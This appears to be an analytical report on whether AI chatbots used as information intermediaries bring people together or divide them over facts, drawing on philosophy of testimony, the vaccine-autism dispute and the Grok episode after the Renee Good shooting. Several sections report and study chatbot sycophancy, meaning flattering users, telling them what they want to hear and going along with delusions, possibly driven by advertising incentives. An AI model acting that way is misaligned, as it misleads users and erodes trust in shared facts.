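# Whether AI Intermediaries Erode a Society's Ability to Resolve Factual Disagreement

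## How people know what they cannot check for themselves

Most of what people believe about medicine, history, the economy or last night's news comes from others, such as doctors, reporters, statistical agencies, courts and textbooks, and they have usually checked none of it themselves. They settle most factual disagreements the same way, by turning to a source that both sides accept. Many people now get information from these sources through AI systems such as ChatGPT, released in 2022, which answer questions, summarise documents and check claims. Researchers disagree about how this affects a society's ability to settle factual disputes. Some expect AI to divide people, some expect it to bring them together, some worry about agreement that nobody can check, and some expect little change. Each view depends on assumptions about how people knew things before AI.

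Suppose a parent has heard that vaccines cause autism, and her one-year-old is due for a measles vaccine. She has never followed thousands of children for years to compare those who had the vaccine with those who did not. If someone gave her the data from such a study, she probably could not tell whether the statisticians had handled it properly. Her information comes from a paediatrician who says the vaccine is safe, a leaflet, some news stories, and a cousin who says it isn't.

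Decades of studies on her question show that vaccines do not cause autism, according to *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026), a page from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group. But in November 2025 the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) recounts. In August 2026 the Trump administration was working to carry out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which the president had publicly blamed for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, reported that research led behind closed doors by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence of a link. That same month the fact-checkers Yandell, McDonald and colleagues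 (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview*, found that Kennedy had made false, misleading and baseless claims on several health topics, including what the science shows about autism and vaccination. Advice to "ask the authorities" therefore no longer helps the parent much, because she first has to work out which authorities to ask.

### Believing what someone says

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case of coming to believe something because someone says so. The paediatrician's reassurance, the leaflet, the cousin's warning and a stranger's directions are all testimony. Hardly anyone in the field doubts that people can learn things this way. *Testimony* (Gelfert, 2018) describes the debate as being about how and when they do.

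Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. They are called reductionists because they think justified belief in what people say reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, a hearer might reason that the speaker said it and people like her have been right before, so it is probably true. Reductionists worry that dropping this requirement would license gullibility, because a reader would then be justified in believing any anonymous blogger she had no reason to distrust.

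One version of reductionism requires grounds for thinking that testimony in general is reliable, but these can be hard to get without relying on more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives an example: to confirm what Alice said, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is honest she may have to ask Carly, so she either goes in a circle or never stops. The entry also covers a more modest version, which requires reasons to trust only this speaker on this occasion. This is easier to meet, since someone whose friend keeps announcing new puppies can check those reports by looking at the puppies. Still, three-year-olds have no such record of their parents' reliability and seem to learn from them anyway, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer while knowing almost nothing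 about the stranger.

Anti-reductionists conclude that people may trust by default. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry states this as a rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may properly accept what a speaker asserts unless she has a special reason to object. Defenders of the view, going back to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century, compare testimony to eyesight, which people rely on without first proving it reliable. Critics answer that a speaker, unlike an eye, can choose to lie. They also object that the view permits gullibility. In one example, aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which records that hungry tigers have eaten their friends. Critics say the finder would not be justified in believing it, even with no evidence against it. Hybrid views require the hearer to have some modest reasons for trust and the speaker to be reliable in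 fact.

The choice between these camps matters less to the parent in the clinic than it might seem. If she is entitled by default to believe what people tell her, that applies to both the paediatrician and the cousin, who contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, pointed out that default principles do not help here, because nobody can be entitled, all things considered, to believe two incompatible claims. To choose between them, she has to find out something about the speakers.

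### Why it can be rational to defer

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) started from the case in which the hearer is least able to check what she is told, because she cannot follow the science. Epistemic dependence means believing something on another person's word without having the reasons that support it, and often without being able to assess them.

Hardwig's argument begins with an expert who has evidence for a claim because she has carried out the inquiry, and a layperson who has not. The layperson is not competent to do the research and perhaps could never become so. He cannot judge the merits of what the expert found, and may not even understand it. Hardwig used himself as an example, taking his "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" as a sign that he might never possess the evidence for relativity, however long he worked at it.

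A layperson who cannot check a claim can still have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. Hardwig held that this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational. The argument for this is that the alternative seems absurd. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever take in. If it were irrational to believe something without having the evidence for it, most beliefs in such a culture would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the culture learned more.

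Hardwig concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." A person can read up and think for herself on a few questions, but he argued that if she tries to do this for every question, her beliefs will be cruder and less tested than if she had deferred to experts. Checking up on the experts doesn't make her independent either, because the way to check a cardiologist is to ask other doctors. That makes the chain longer (she has reason to think that one doctor has reason to think that another has reason to think so) and leaves her as dependent as before.

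Hardwig thought a layperson has grounds for refusing to defer to an expert if she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from them. Such charges carry more weight coming from a layperson than from another expert, because experts can test each other's arguments directly, which will expose bias. Where expert opinion really divides, Hardwig granted that a layperson who cannot rank the experts has no method for settling the matter, and must either suspend belief or believe on some admittedly non-rational basis. It therefore matters a great deal whether she can tell a real division among experts from an apparent one.

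Scientists also rely on work they have not checked, so nobody can choose to believe only scientists who have checked everything for themselves. Hardwig's main example was a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate the 47 they were after. Many of the 99 would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. The experimenters could not have made the revisions to theory that their result might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the machine. Vaccine research involves the same kind of reliance on a different scale, since the statistician depends on the nurses who recorded the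 fevers and the laboratory that ran the blood tests.

Hardwig thought that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence for it, or the research community as a whole knows it and no single member does.

Critics have repeatedly objected to Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reasons for believing an expert, though good, are not *evidence* for what the expert says. On his view, the case for the vaccine's safety gets no stronger when the parent learns that her doctor has seen good studies. Most people would say that a doctor's word is evidence, and Moretti argues in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* that they are right. He reports an objection by the philosopher Ben Almassi that this claim undermines the rest of Hardwig's theory. Experts get much of what they believe from other experts, so if testimony is not evidence, they often have no evidence for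 what they say. The layperson's reason for trusting them, that they have such evidence, is then often false.

Moretti's own objection uses probability. Call the claim P, the expert's assertion of it E, and the proposition that the expert has strong evidence for it K. Something is evidence for P, on the usual Bayesian reading, if learning it raises the probability of P. Now suppose three things:

- Hearing the expert makes it likelier that she has strong evidence: Pr(K | E) > Pr(K).
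- Her having strong evidence makes the claim likelier: Pr(P | K) > Pr(P).
- Her saying so does not count against the claim once it is settled whether she has the evidence: Pr(P | E and K) ≥ Pr(P | K), and Pr(P | E and not-K) ≥ Pr(P | not-K).

It follows that Pr(P | E) > Pr(P), so the testimony is evidence after all. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the parent is 40 percent confident that her doctor has strong evidence of safety. She thinks the vaccine is 98 percent likely to be safe if the doctor has that evidence and 50 percent likely if not, so her overall confidence that it is safe is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 69 percent. The doctor's assurance then raises her confidence that the doctor has strong evidence from 40 to 90 percent. If the assurance matters only through what it indicates about the evidence, her confidence that the vaccine is safe rises to about 93 percent.

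Hardwig anticipated this kind of objection and replied in a footnote that most of his argument survives as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. Moretti allows that the thesis could be narrowed further, to a claim about evidence for the community as a whole, though he thinks this would make it much less interesting. That narrower claim, at least, looks right, since a parent's trust in her doctor gives researchers no new evidence. But the doctor's word is evidence for the parent herself, and evidence varies in strength, so she can weigh one expert's word against another's.

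### Choosing between rival experts

Goldman thought that Hardwig overstated how blind a layperson's trust in experts has to be. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think that one expert's are better than a rival's. Goldman listed five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

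The experts' arguments are the least promising evidence, or at least the easiest to misuse. A novice cannot check most of an expert's premises, so she cannot rely on following the reasoning. But she can watch how an exchange goes. If one side answers every point with a rebuttal and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first side knows the subject better, even if she cannot judge any of the rebuttals herself. Goldman warned that quickness and polish are much weaker signs, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have plenty of both.

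Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they could have reached different answers, so a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Credentials are also a form of agreement. A medical degree means that other doctors judged its holder competent, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had extensive credentialing but doubtful expertise.

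Experts' interests are often easier to discover. A 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs found that 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap alone does not prove distortion, since companies may fund the more promising drugs, but knowing who funded a study still helps a novice judge it. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for her to see, because the people she would ask about it have the same bias.

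Goldman suspected that experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging them. She can score some past answers to questions she could not have answered herself, because some claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone in the year 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown an ability that laypeople can recognise without sharing it.

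This method is hard to apply to vaccine safety. The parent will see how her own child turns out, but one child is almost no evidence about whether vaccines cause autism, and she cannot observe the pattern across hundreds of thousands of children as she can observe an eclipse. Credentials are also harder to rely on now that a CDC page conflicts with the research. Considering sources' interests helps her more. Kennedy has made false claims in public that cast doubt on vaccines, so the failure of research under him to find a link is slightly stronger evidence than the same result from a vaccine manufacturer would be, but only slightly, because the research is unfinished.

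Trusting well is different from trusting a lot. Goldman distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one, and people can trust a source on either basis. *Well-placed trust* rises and falls with the source's reliability, whereas trust can be high whether or not the source deserves it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) makes a related distinction. It describes trust as a disposition to believe what a source conveys without working through an inference each time, and holds that such trust can ground knowledge when it is discriminating and responds to warning signs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of trust that doesn't respond to them. Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes whatever Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully reports that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but would have done so just as firmly with massive evidence that Kevin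 was joking. Many philosophers would say that Quinn does not know that Kevin is moving, even though his belief is true and his source is excellent.

The same goes for institutions. A parent who believed the CDC's vaccine pages as much after they changed in November 2025 as she had before showed high and steady trust, but it was not well placed, because it did not respond to the change. Whether a fall in public trust is bad news therefore depends on whether the institutions deserved to lose it.

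### From one hearer to a society

Suppose the parent's cousin is careful too. She has a practitioner who has treated her family well for years, the practitioner vouches for a researcher, and the researcher says that vaccines cause autism. Each woman has a chain of the kind Hardwig described, with some reason to trust the next link, but the two chains have no one in common. Neither woman can offer evidence that the other could assess. Trying harder may not help, because each will keep relying on the advisers she already has.

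It would help if both chains ran through a shared *trust structure*, the set of sources, checks, reputations and penalties that let strangers rely on the same account of the facts. Medical licensing, peer review, malpractice courts and newspapers that print corrections are all part of it. Much of it works through *answerability*, meaning a source's exposure to being questioned, corrected and penalized for error. Hardwig's remark about bias then becomes a point about institutions, because a layperson cannot catch a dishonest expert but other experts can. She is safe in deferring roughly to the extent that those other experts have a reason to look and a way to tell her what they find.

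There is no standard account of what it takes for a society to resolve a factual dispute. In this report, people resolve a disagreement when they reach an answer by a process that both sides accept, that tends towards the truth, and that they can reopen when it errs. These are the tests of acceptance, accuracy and correctability. Others could reasonably define resolution differently (a lawyer might well put finality above the right to reopen). This definition is useful because a process can pass some of the tests and fail others.

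If the parent and her cousin agree to toss a coin over whether the vaccine is safe, they both accept the process, but it has no tendency to reach the truth. Research on vaccines and autism has the reverse problem. There is good reason to think it is accurate, and anyone with new data can reopen the question, but part of the public, and now part of the US government, does not accept its conclusions.

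Accuracy here describes the process as a whole rather than each answer, and even a good process produces some wrong answers. Doctors long agreed, wrongly, that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren produced evidence that a bacterium caused a great many of them, and over the following years the profession came to accept this. The error was corrected because medicine had journals in which two little-known researchers could publish, and colleagues who could repeat their work.

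A panel of excellent doctors could issue verdicts on medical questions without giving reasons, keeping records or hearing appeals. If the panel were nearly always right and everyone believed it, the arrangement would provide acceptance and accuracy but not correctability, because nobody outside the panel could find out when it made a mistake. This kind of failure is the hardest to notice, since on an ordinary day nothing looks wrong.

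### What an AI intermediary does

An *AI intermediary* is an AI system that answers questions, or summarises or checks claims, for people who would otherwise have gone to a human source or a document. A parent uses one when she asks ChatGPT a question instead of phoning the clinic, or when she runs a web search and reads only the AI-written summary at the top. An AI system that helps a laboratory design a vaccine is not an intermediary in this sense.

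Several stages produce the answer she gets. In *pretraining*, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) processes an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. A training procedure adjusts the numbers until the network is good at predicting the next fragment of text. To predict well, the network has to absorb much of what people have written about vaccines. The procedure rewards correct predictions of the text, whether or not the text is true.

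The developer turns this text predictor into an assistant through *post-training*. Staff supply examples of good answers, human raters or other AI models score the network's attempts, and further training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. The developer's decisions about tone, caution and how to treat disputed subjects shape the assistant at this stage, as do the raters' own preferences.

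Many systems then add *web retrieval*. The system runs a search, copies text from some of the pages it finds, and composes a reply from that text and the user's question. A retrieved answer about vaccines can therefore change on the day a government website changes, without any new training. Some systems also have a *memory* of the user. They store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the question, so two people who type the same words may be giving the system different material. The system writes the reply a fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice among likely continuations, so one person who asks twice may get two wordings.

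This adds a link to the parent's chain, and many other people now have the same link in theirs. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, surveyed 5,119 US adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. It found that 49 percent use AI chatbots, up from 33 percent in the summer of 2024 (the wording of the question changed in between), and that 24 percent use them every day. Of all adults, 42 percent search for information with chatbots, 20 percent get medical advice from them and 13 percent get news. More people read AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. Sixty percent read the summaries, and another 10 percent are not sure whether they do. At least some of those readers never use a chatbot and saw an AI answer because a search engine showed them one.

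Gottfried and colleagues found that 45 percent of people who do not use chatbots give distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a major reason, while 58 percent of users think chatbots help them stay informed. The usage questions covered whether people ever do these things, not how much they rely on the answers. A parent who once asked a chatbot about a rash and then called the doctor falls into the same 20 percent as one who decided about the measles vaccine based only on a chatbot's answer.

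## Whether AI will divide people over facts or bring them together

Suppose the parent and her cousin each ask a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism. The answers could give them some common ground, or leave each more convinced that the other is foolish. In 2026 several writers forecast one outcome or the other, and both camps compared chatbots to social media. The optimists think chatbots work in nearly the opposite way to a social media feed, while the pessimists think chatbot companies are adopting the business model that made the feeds divisive.

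### The shooting of Renee Good

On January 7, 2026, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. Video came out the same day, and people who watched it disagreed about whether she was trying to run him over. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews describes what happened after Paul Graham, a technology investor and critic of President Trump, commented on the killing on X. (Matthews mistakenly gives the year as 2025.) Many people on the tech right attacked Graham, and Elon Musk, who owns X, drew more conservatives to the post. Some of the people replying then asked Grok, a chatbot from Musk's company xAI that X users can tag in a conversation, whether Good was trying to run Ross over.

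Grok, Musk's chatbot, answered that Good had not been trying to hit Ross. When another user asked whether Ross had been justified in using lethal force, Grok answered that he had not. These answers contradicted many of the people Musk had brought to the thread. According to Matthews, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered the same questions similarly, with perhaps a few more caveats.

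This is good evidence that the chatbots agreed with each other, at least about what a video showed, but it is not evidence that anyone in the thread changed their mind. People could also agree on everything in the video and still disagree about whether the shooting was justified, which is partly a legal and moral question. According to The Daily Beast's *Katie Miller Melts Down at Woke ChatGPT Take*, Katie Miller, a conservative podcaster, complained that ChatGPT had got the sequence of events wrong and called xAI "the only truth-seeking AI". She probably would not have liked Grok's answers in Graham's thread either. AI also added to the confusion. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes AI images of Ross, who wore a mask in the eyewitness videos, circulating in the hours after the shooting.

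### Converging and diverging media

Matthews used the episode to introduce a theory that some communication technologies are "converging", meaning they make people's pictures of the world more similar, while others are "diverging", meaning they make those pictures more varied.

His classic example of a diverging technology is the printing press. It let Lutherans reach a mass audience, which earlier heretics such as the Lollards and Hussites never could. It also let readers compare texts that a twelfth-century monk could not have, so they noticed contradictions and began to argue about them. His modern example is social media, where algorithms select different posts for each user, so members of one family can receive contradictory information.

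Network television is his main example of convergence. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the American televisions in use at the dinner hour were tuned to one of three newscasts. A channel with dozens of rivals gains by being different, but the three networks had little to gain from it, so their programmes came to resemble each other. All three relied heavily on politicians, officials and spokesmen for important organisations.

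Matthews writes that television brought viewers together on "an inherently limited and slanted consensus." In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) is harsher, adding that this media environment helped the government wage "a barbaric war in the name of lies." By the three tests, network news did well on acceptance and much less well on accuracy and correctability. The consensus could change, though, and a few years after the firing Smith's views on civil disobedience were acceptable on air because the mood of the country and of the news organisations had shifted.

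A handful of historical cases is too few to support much of a general rule about media, and these cases are less tidy than the theory suggests. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that the printing press also had centralising effects, since a London standard displaced many varieties of English, and standardised laws and centralised records depended on cheap printed text. Radio fits the theory badly too, because in the 1930s Charles Coughlin used it to call for an end to democracy and to praise Hitler. In an essay on AI and public debate republished by Asia Times, the economics blogger Noah Smith says he thinks men like Coughlin gave way to staid, centrist broadcasters because a few companies came to dominate the market. If he is right, the number of competitors matters at least as much as the technology.

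Only the largest companies and some governments can afford to train a leading model, according to The Argument, and the companies use overlapping training data and hire from the same small pool of researchers. Matthews groups chatbots with television because they are central systems that, until a user supplies some context, "behave basically the same way for everyone."

### The argument that chatbots strengthen expert opinion

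People could converge on a mistake. The philosopher Dan Williams makes a more specific claim in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 3, 2026). He thinks chatbots shift influence back towards experts, an effect he calls "technocratising". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces the word to his essay. Williams had already argued in Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy?* (2025) that the internet and social media radically democratised public debate by removing elite gatekeepers. He did not mean this simply as praise, because the gatekeepers had kept out conspiracy theories and quack medicine as well as neglected grievances.

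AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* reports three reasons Williams gives for expecting chatbots to work differently. First, their training steers them towards what most experts think. Second, a chatbot can apply an enormous store of knowledge to one person's question and keep answering follow-ups. Williams's own example is vaccines and autism, where he says a chatbot can go through the kinds of evidence and address the user's specific doubts. The cousin could raise every objection her practitioner has taught her, at any hour, which no paediatrician has time for. Third, experts educating the public can be or seem condescending, whereas a chatbot is usually polite, and nobody loses face when it corrects them.

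*Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes another argument from Williams, based on commercial incentives. AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone. A chatbot that gave partisan or false information would be a worse product and would expose its maker to lawsuits and embarrassment.

The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) points to the "Freedom Phone", which conservative influencers promoted in 2021 for $500 and which turned out to be a rebranded Chinese phone that normally sold for $119. Most people don't consider politics when they buy a phone, and he expects them to choose a chatbot the same way, for its usefulness. He also thinks there are limits to how partisan a capable system can be. When Musk tried to make Grok "anti-woke", it began to echo Nazi accounts, and xAI backed down. But that was only one botched attempt,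 and Hanania grants that Grok still leans slightly right. So a more careful company might manage a tilt that few users notice.

John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* reached a similar view by considering the cost of publishing. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 28, 2026), he argued that the printing press and TikTok let more people publish and amplified radical voices, while radio and television were so expensive to enter that only elites and experts had access. He grouped chatbots with radio and television as expensive to enter. He also reported a test in which the main chatbots nudged users away from extreme positions, though James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the users were simulated.

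Smith expects convergence for a different reason. A Democrat mostly talks politics with other Democrats, but a chatbot's training data comes from both parties, so its answers are closer to the country's average opinion. Smith's and Williams's claims give the same prediction on vaccines, but different ones wherever most of the public disagrees with the specialists. If Smith's mechanism is stronger, chatbots will pull people towards the popular error there. He seems aware of this, since he expects opinion to move towards a consensus "whether or not the consensus is right."

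The convergence argument, put together from these writers, has five premises:

1. People on opposite sides of a dispute take many of their factual questions to the same few chatbots, or to chatbots that closely resemble each other. (Empirical.)
2. Those chatbots give the two sides much the same answer. (Empirical.)
3. The answer usually follows expert opinion. (Empirical.)
4. People move towards the answer, including some who would have rejected it from a human expert. (Empirical.)
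5. Companies will keep earning more from accurate answers than from pleasing ones, so the second and third premises will stay true. (An empirical forecast, which rests on a theory about incentives.)

If all five assumptions hold, opposing groups will agree more about facts than they would with social media alone. That would be good only if expert opinion is usually worth following and the agreement is worth the loss of variety in opinion. The first condition is empirical and has to be checked question by question, but the second is a value judgement. Williams accepts that there is a downside. In a passage quoted in Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong".

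Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage of a decade* quotes Williams calling the thesis "highly speculative" and saying that it rests mainly on his own extensive use of chatbots. A philosopher who asks careful questions is not a typical user, so this is rather weak evidence about premises 2 and 4. Williams also expects the effect to appear only "at the margin". Hvylya's *Anti-social media* reports that he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would very likely do far more to reduce right-wing populism.

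### The argument from advertising

William Brady and Eli Finkel, Northwestern University professors who have spent years studying political polarisation, look at how the companies earn their money in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They begin in 2009, when Facebook began sorting posts by popularity instead of by time. Twitter and YouTube followed similar paths. All three relied on advertising, so they needed people to stay on their apps for as long as possible.

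In Brady and Finkel's account, social media platforms polarised people without intending to. Posts full of moral outrage held people's attention, so the algorithms spread them, and users who got likes for expressing outrage learned to do it again. An earlier study of 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets (Brady and colleagues, 2021) supports the last step. It found that people who received positive feedback for expressing outrage became more likely to express it later. Milli and colleagues (2024) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with a chronological feed and found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. Smith quotes both studies in his Asia Times essay to support convergence, so the two camps agree about what went wrong with social media.

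Brady and Finkel then discuss *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the evidence does not warrant it. They say researchers have found it in all the leading assistants, including in political conversations. AI companies are also turning to advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and by February hundreds of millions of people on the free version could see them. Within six weeks the company was earning from them at a rate of more than $100 million a year, from over 600 advertisers. Google had told advertisers that it planned to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot in 2026, and Meta was already using people's conversations with its assistant to target ads on its other services.

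Brady and Finkel worry less that a drug company will buy a favourable answer than that a company paid for attention will make many small design choices that favour whatever keeps people talking. They therefore think OpenAI's assurance that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" misses the point. Suppose a company paid for attention tests two versions of its chatbot. One tells the cousin plainly that her researcher is mistaken, and she closes the app. The other begins by praising her for asking questions and dwells on what scientists still don't know, and she comes back the next evening. If the company keeps whichever version brings more people back, it will mislead her about vaccines even though no one there decided to.

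Their argument also comes to five premises:

1. Social media became divisive largely because its owners sold advertising and so built it to hold attention. (Empirical, about the past.)
2. Chatbots already tend to tell users what they want to hear. (Empirical.)
3. Chatbot companies will come to depend on advertising, or on something else that rewards time spent. (An empirical forecast, already partly true.)
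4. Flattery brings people back more reliably than correction does. (Empirical.)
5. Companies that earn money from attention will drift towards flattery even if nobody there intends it. (A theory about incentives, which rests mainly on the comparison with social media.)

Sycophancy divides people over facts only if it changes the factual content of a chatbot's answers, so that each side hears its own version confirmed. The conclusion needs this step, but Brady and Finkel pass over it quickly. A chatbot can call someone's essay brilliant, or her worry understandable, and still tell her that vaccines do not cause autism. Milder flattery might even help, since Williams argues in part that people take correction better from something polite.

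### How the two sides answer each other

Williams thinks accuracy is profitable, while Brady and Finkel think attention is, and both views could be right about different customers. Hanania's point that "People pay for these models because they want accurate representations of the world" applies to paying users, but the advertisements went to users of ChatGPT's free version.

Brady and Finkel mention broadcast television as an earlier business that made money by capturing attention. This example counts against their argument, or at least against the claim that advertising is enough to divide people, because American network television lived on advertising and was Matthews's best case of convergence. According to Vox, each network wanted the broadest possible audience, so it avoided views that would put many people off. But a network had to show everyone the same programme, whereas a feed or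 a chatbot can show each user something different. A chatbot can draw on the conversation so far and perhaps a memory of earlier ones. Advertising therefore seems to divide people when the seller can also tailor the product. Adding this condition repairs Brady and Finkel's argument, but makes much depend on how far chatbots tailor facts as well as tone.

Hanania argues that there is little market for a chatbot that advertises itself as telling people what they want to hear, because people need to believe they are getting the truth before it can influence them. He is surely right about that, but his argument does not address the worry about flattery. A sycophantic chatbot would not advertise its flattery, and a user who came back to it would think she had found an unusually fair-minded source.

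Matthews takes sycophancy more seriously than anyone else in the convergence camp, and says it gives him "the most pause". In the worst cases, chatbots have gone along with users' delusions, an extreme form of disagreement with everyone else about the facts. He is inclined to think that this happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of large payouts to people who are harmed is pushing companies to train this behavior away. But he admits he doesn't know this, and that such cases may be more common than he thinks.

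The two camps also disagree about the best-known experiment in the area. In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Hanania and Smith both rely on this result, and Hanania notes that the effect lasted for months. Brady and Finkel reply that chatbots in studies like this one were designed to challenge users with evidence, which is the opposite of what a company chasing engagement would build. The reply seems fair, since the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to persuade, and the cousin's chatbot may have no such instructions. But the result is still evidence that people with fixed views can be moved.

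Even if AI leads people to agree on facts, somebody has to decide what they agree on. Roper, who is sympathetic to Williams, objects that society may have exchanged media owners for AI owners, who have even less interest in holding the powerful to account. Given the example of network television, this objection is a reason to ask who could correct a chatbot consensus once it had formed.

### Missing information and learned distrust

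Much of the convergence argument assumes that people disagree because they get different information. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) distinguished two situations that people often confuse. Someone in an *epistemic bubble* does not hear the other side. This can happen without anyone planning it, because friends tend to share views and a feed shows people more of what they already read. Someone in an *echo chamber* may hear the other side all the time, but the people she trusts have taught her that outsiders are dishonest or corrupt.

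Supplying missing information can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may do nothing or make things worse. A leader who has warned followers that "the media will deny this" looks more reliable when the media do deny it. Nguyen thought that escaping an echo chamber usually requires first restoring trust in some outside person.

If the cousin has only read her practitioner's newsletter, she is in a bubble, and a chatbot that goes through the large studies gives her new information. But if she has come to believe that drug companies control the medical journals, she can discount the chatbot because it learned from those journals. In the Good dispute, many people on both sides had seen the video, so missing information cannot fully explain the disagreement. Miller's dismissal of ChatGPT looks more like the distrust that Nguyen describes, although a person who has watched the video can also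 reject an answer because she thinks it is wrong.

Hanania thinks everyday use of chatbots offers a way past this. People come to trust a chatbot by using it for homework, travel plans and digestive problems, and he doubts that they can stop trusting it when they ask about politics. On Nguyen's account, this trust could matter a great deal because it would give someone in an echo chamber an outside source that nobody had yet taught her to distrust. But it would last only as long as the chatbot kept its reputation, and in January 2026 Miller was already sorting chatbots into honest and dishonest ones. Such trust also makes users more susceptible to flattery. Brady and Finkel count it among the dangers of chatbots because people never trusted a Facebook feed in that way.

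### Measurements that would separate the forecasts

The two forecasts make different predictions about at least five things that researchers can measure.

| What to measure | If chatbots bring people together | If chatbots divide people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same factual question from users with opposite politics, including in long conversations and with memory switched on | The facts stay the same, though the tone may vary | The facts shift towards each user's side |
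| Accuracy when a user pushes back against a correct answer | The answer holds | The answer gives way |
| Belief after using an ordinary chatbot that has no instructions to persuade | People move towards the evidence, even if they distrust experts | People grow more confident in what they already believed |
| Free chatbots with advertising, compared over time with paid ones | Little difference in accuracy or agreement with the user | The free ones become more agreeable and less accurate |
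| Which chatbots people use | Both sides use the same few, or several that give the same answers | Each side moves to a chatbot that suits it |

The third measurement should compare chatbots with what people would otherwise use. Williams claims only that chatbots improve on the social media feeds people would otherwise rely on, so a chatbot could flatter its users a good deal and still leave them less divided than X would. The same chatbot could be worse for someone who would otherwise have phoned a clinic.

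## The worry that people will agree without being able to check

Suppose chatbots do lead people to agree. The parent and her cousin ask different chatbots about the measles vaccine, get the same answer, and both believe it. Some philosophers and AI researchers think their society could still have become worse at settling factual disputes. If the shared answer were wrong, fewer people and institutions might be able to notice the mistake and get it corrected.

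This worry is a problem for both forecasts, because both judge AI mainly by how alike people's beliefs become. Brady and Finkel fear that beliefs will diverge, while Matthews and Dan Williams hope they will converge. On the three tests, AI could raise acceptance, and even accuracy, while correctability fell. The imaginary panel of doctors has the same defect, because it hears no appeals. A divided society has other problems, but at least each side has a motive to look for the other's mistakes.

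### Who checks the filter

Richard Williams (2026), who is not the Dan Williams of the convergence argument, begins *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Experts have what he calls internal trust in each other's results because they can judge the data and methods. Outsiders' trust in those results, which he calls external trust, has to rest on other signs. A vaccine study may deserve every epidemiologist's confidence and still give the parent no reason she can recognise to trust it. "Knowledge intermediaries" such as reporters, podcasters and campaign groups bridge this gap by taking findings to audiences whose worries they understand.

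Richard Williams criticizes the use of AI to police these intermediaries by checking, demoting or deleting what they publish. He argues that AI filters mostly detect generic features of misinformation, so they will pass some misleading claims that lack those features and block some sound claims that have them. His standard example of misinformation is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency reports about 0.001 deaths for every 100 doses of covid vaccine, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths, so someone can mislead people with a real statistic.

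The designers would like to know how often this happens, but they face a circular problem. They can know that the claims the filter removed were false only if they know the filter is reliable, and they can know it is reliable only if they know those claims were false.

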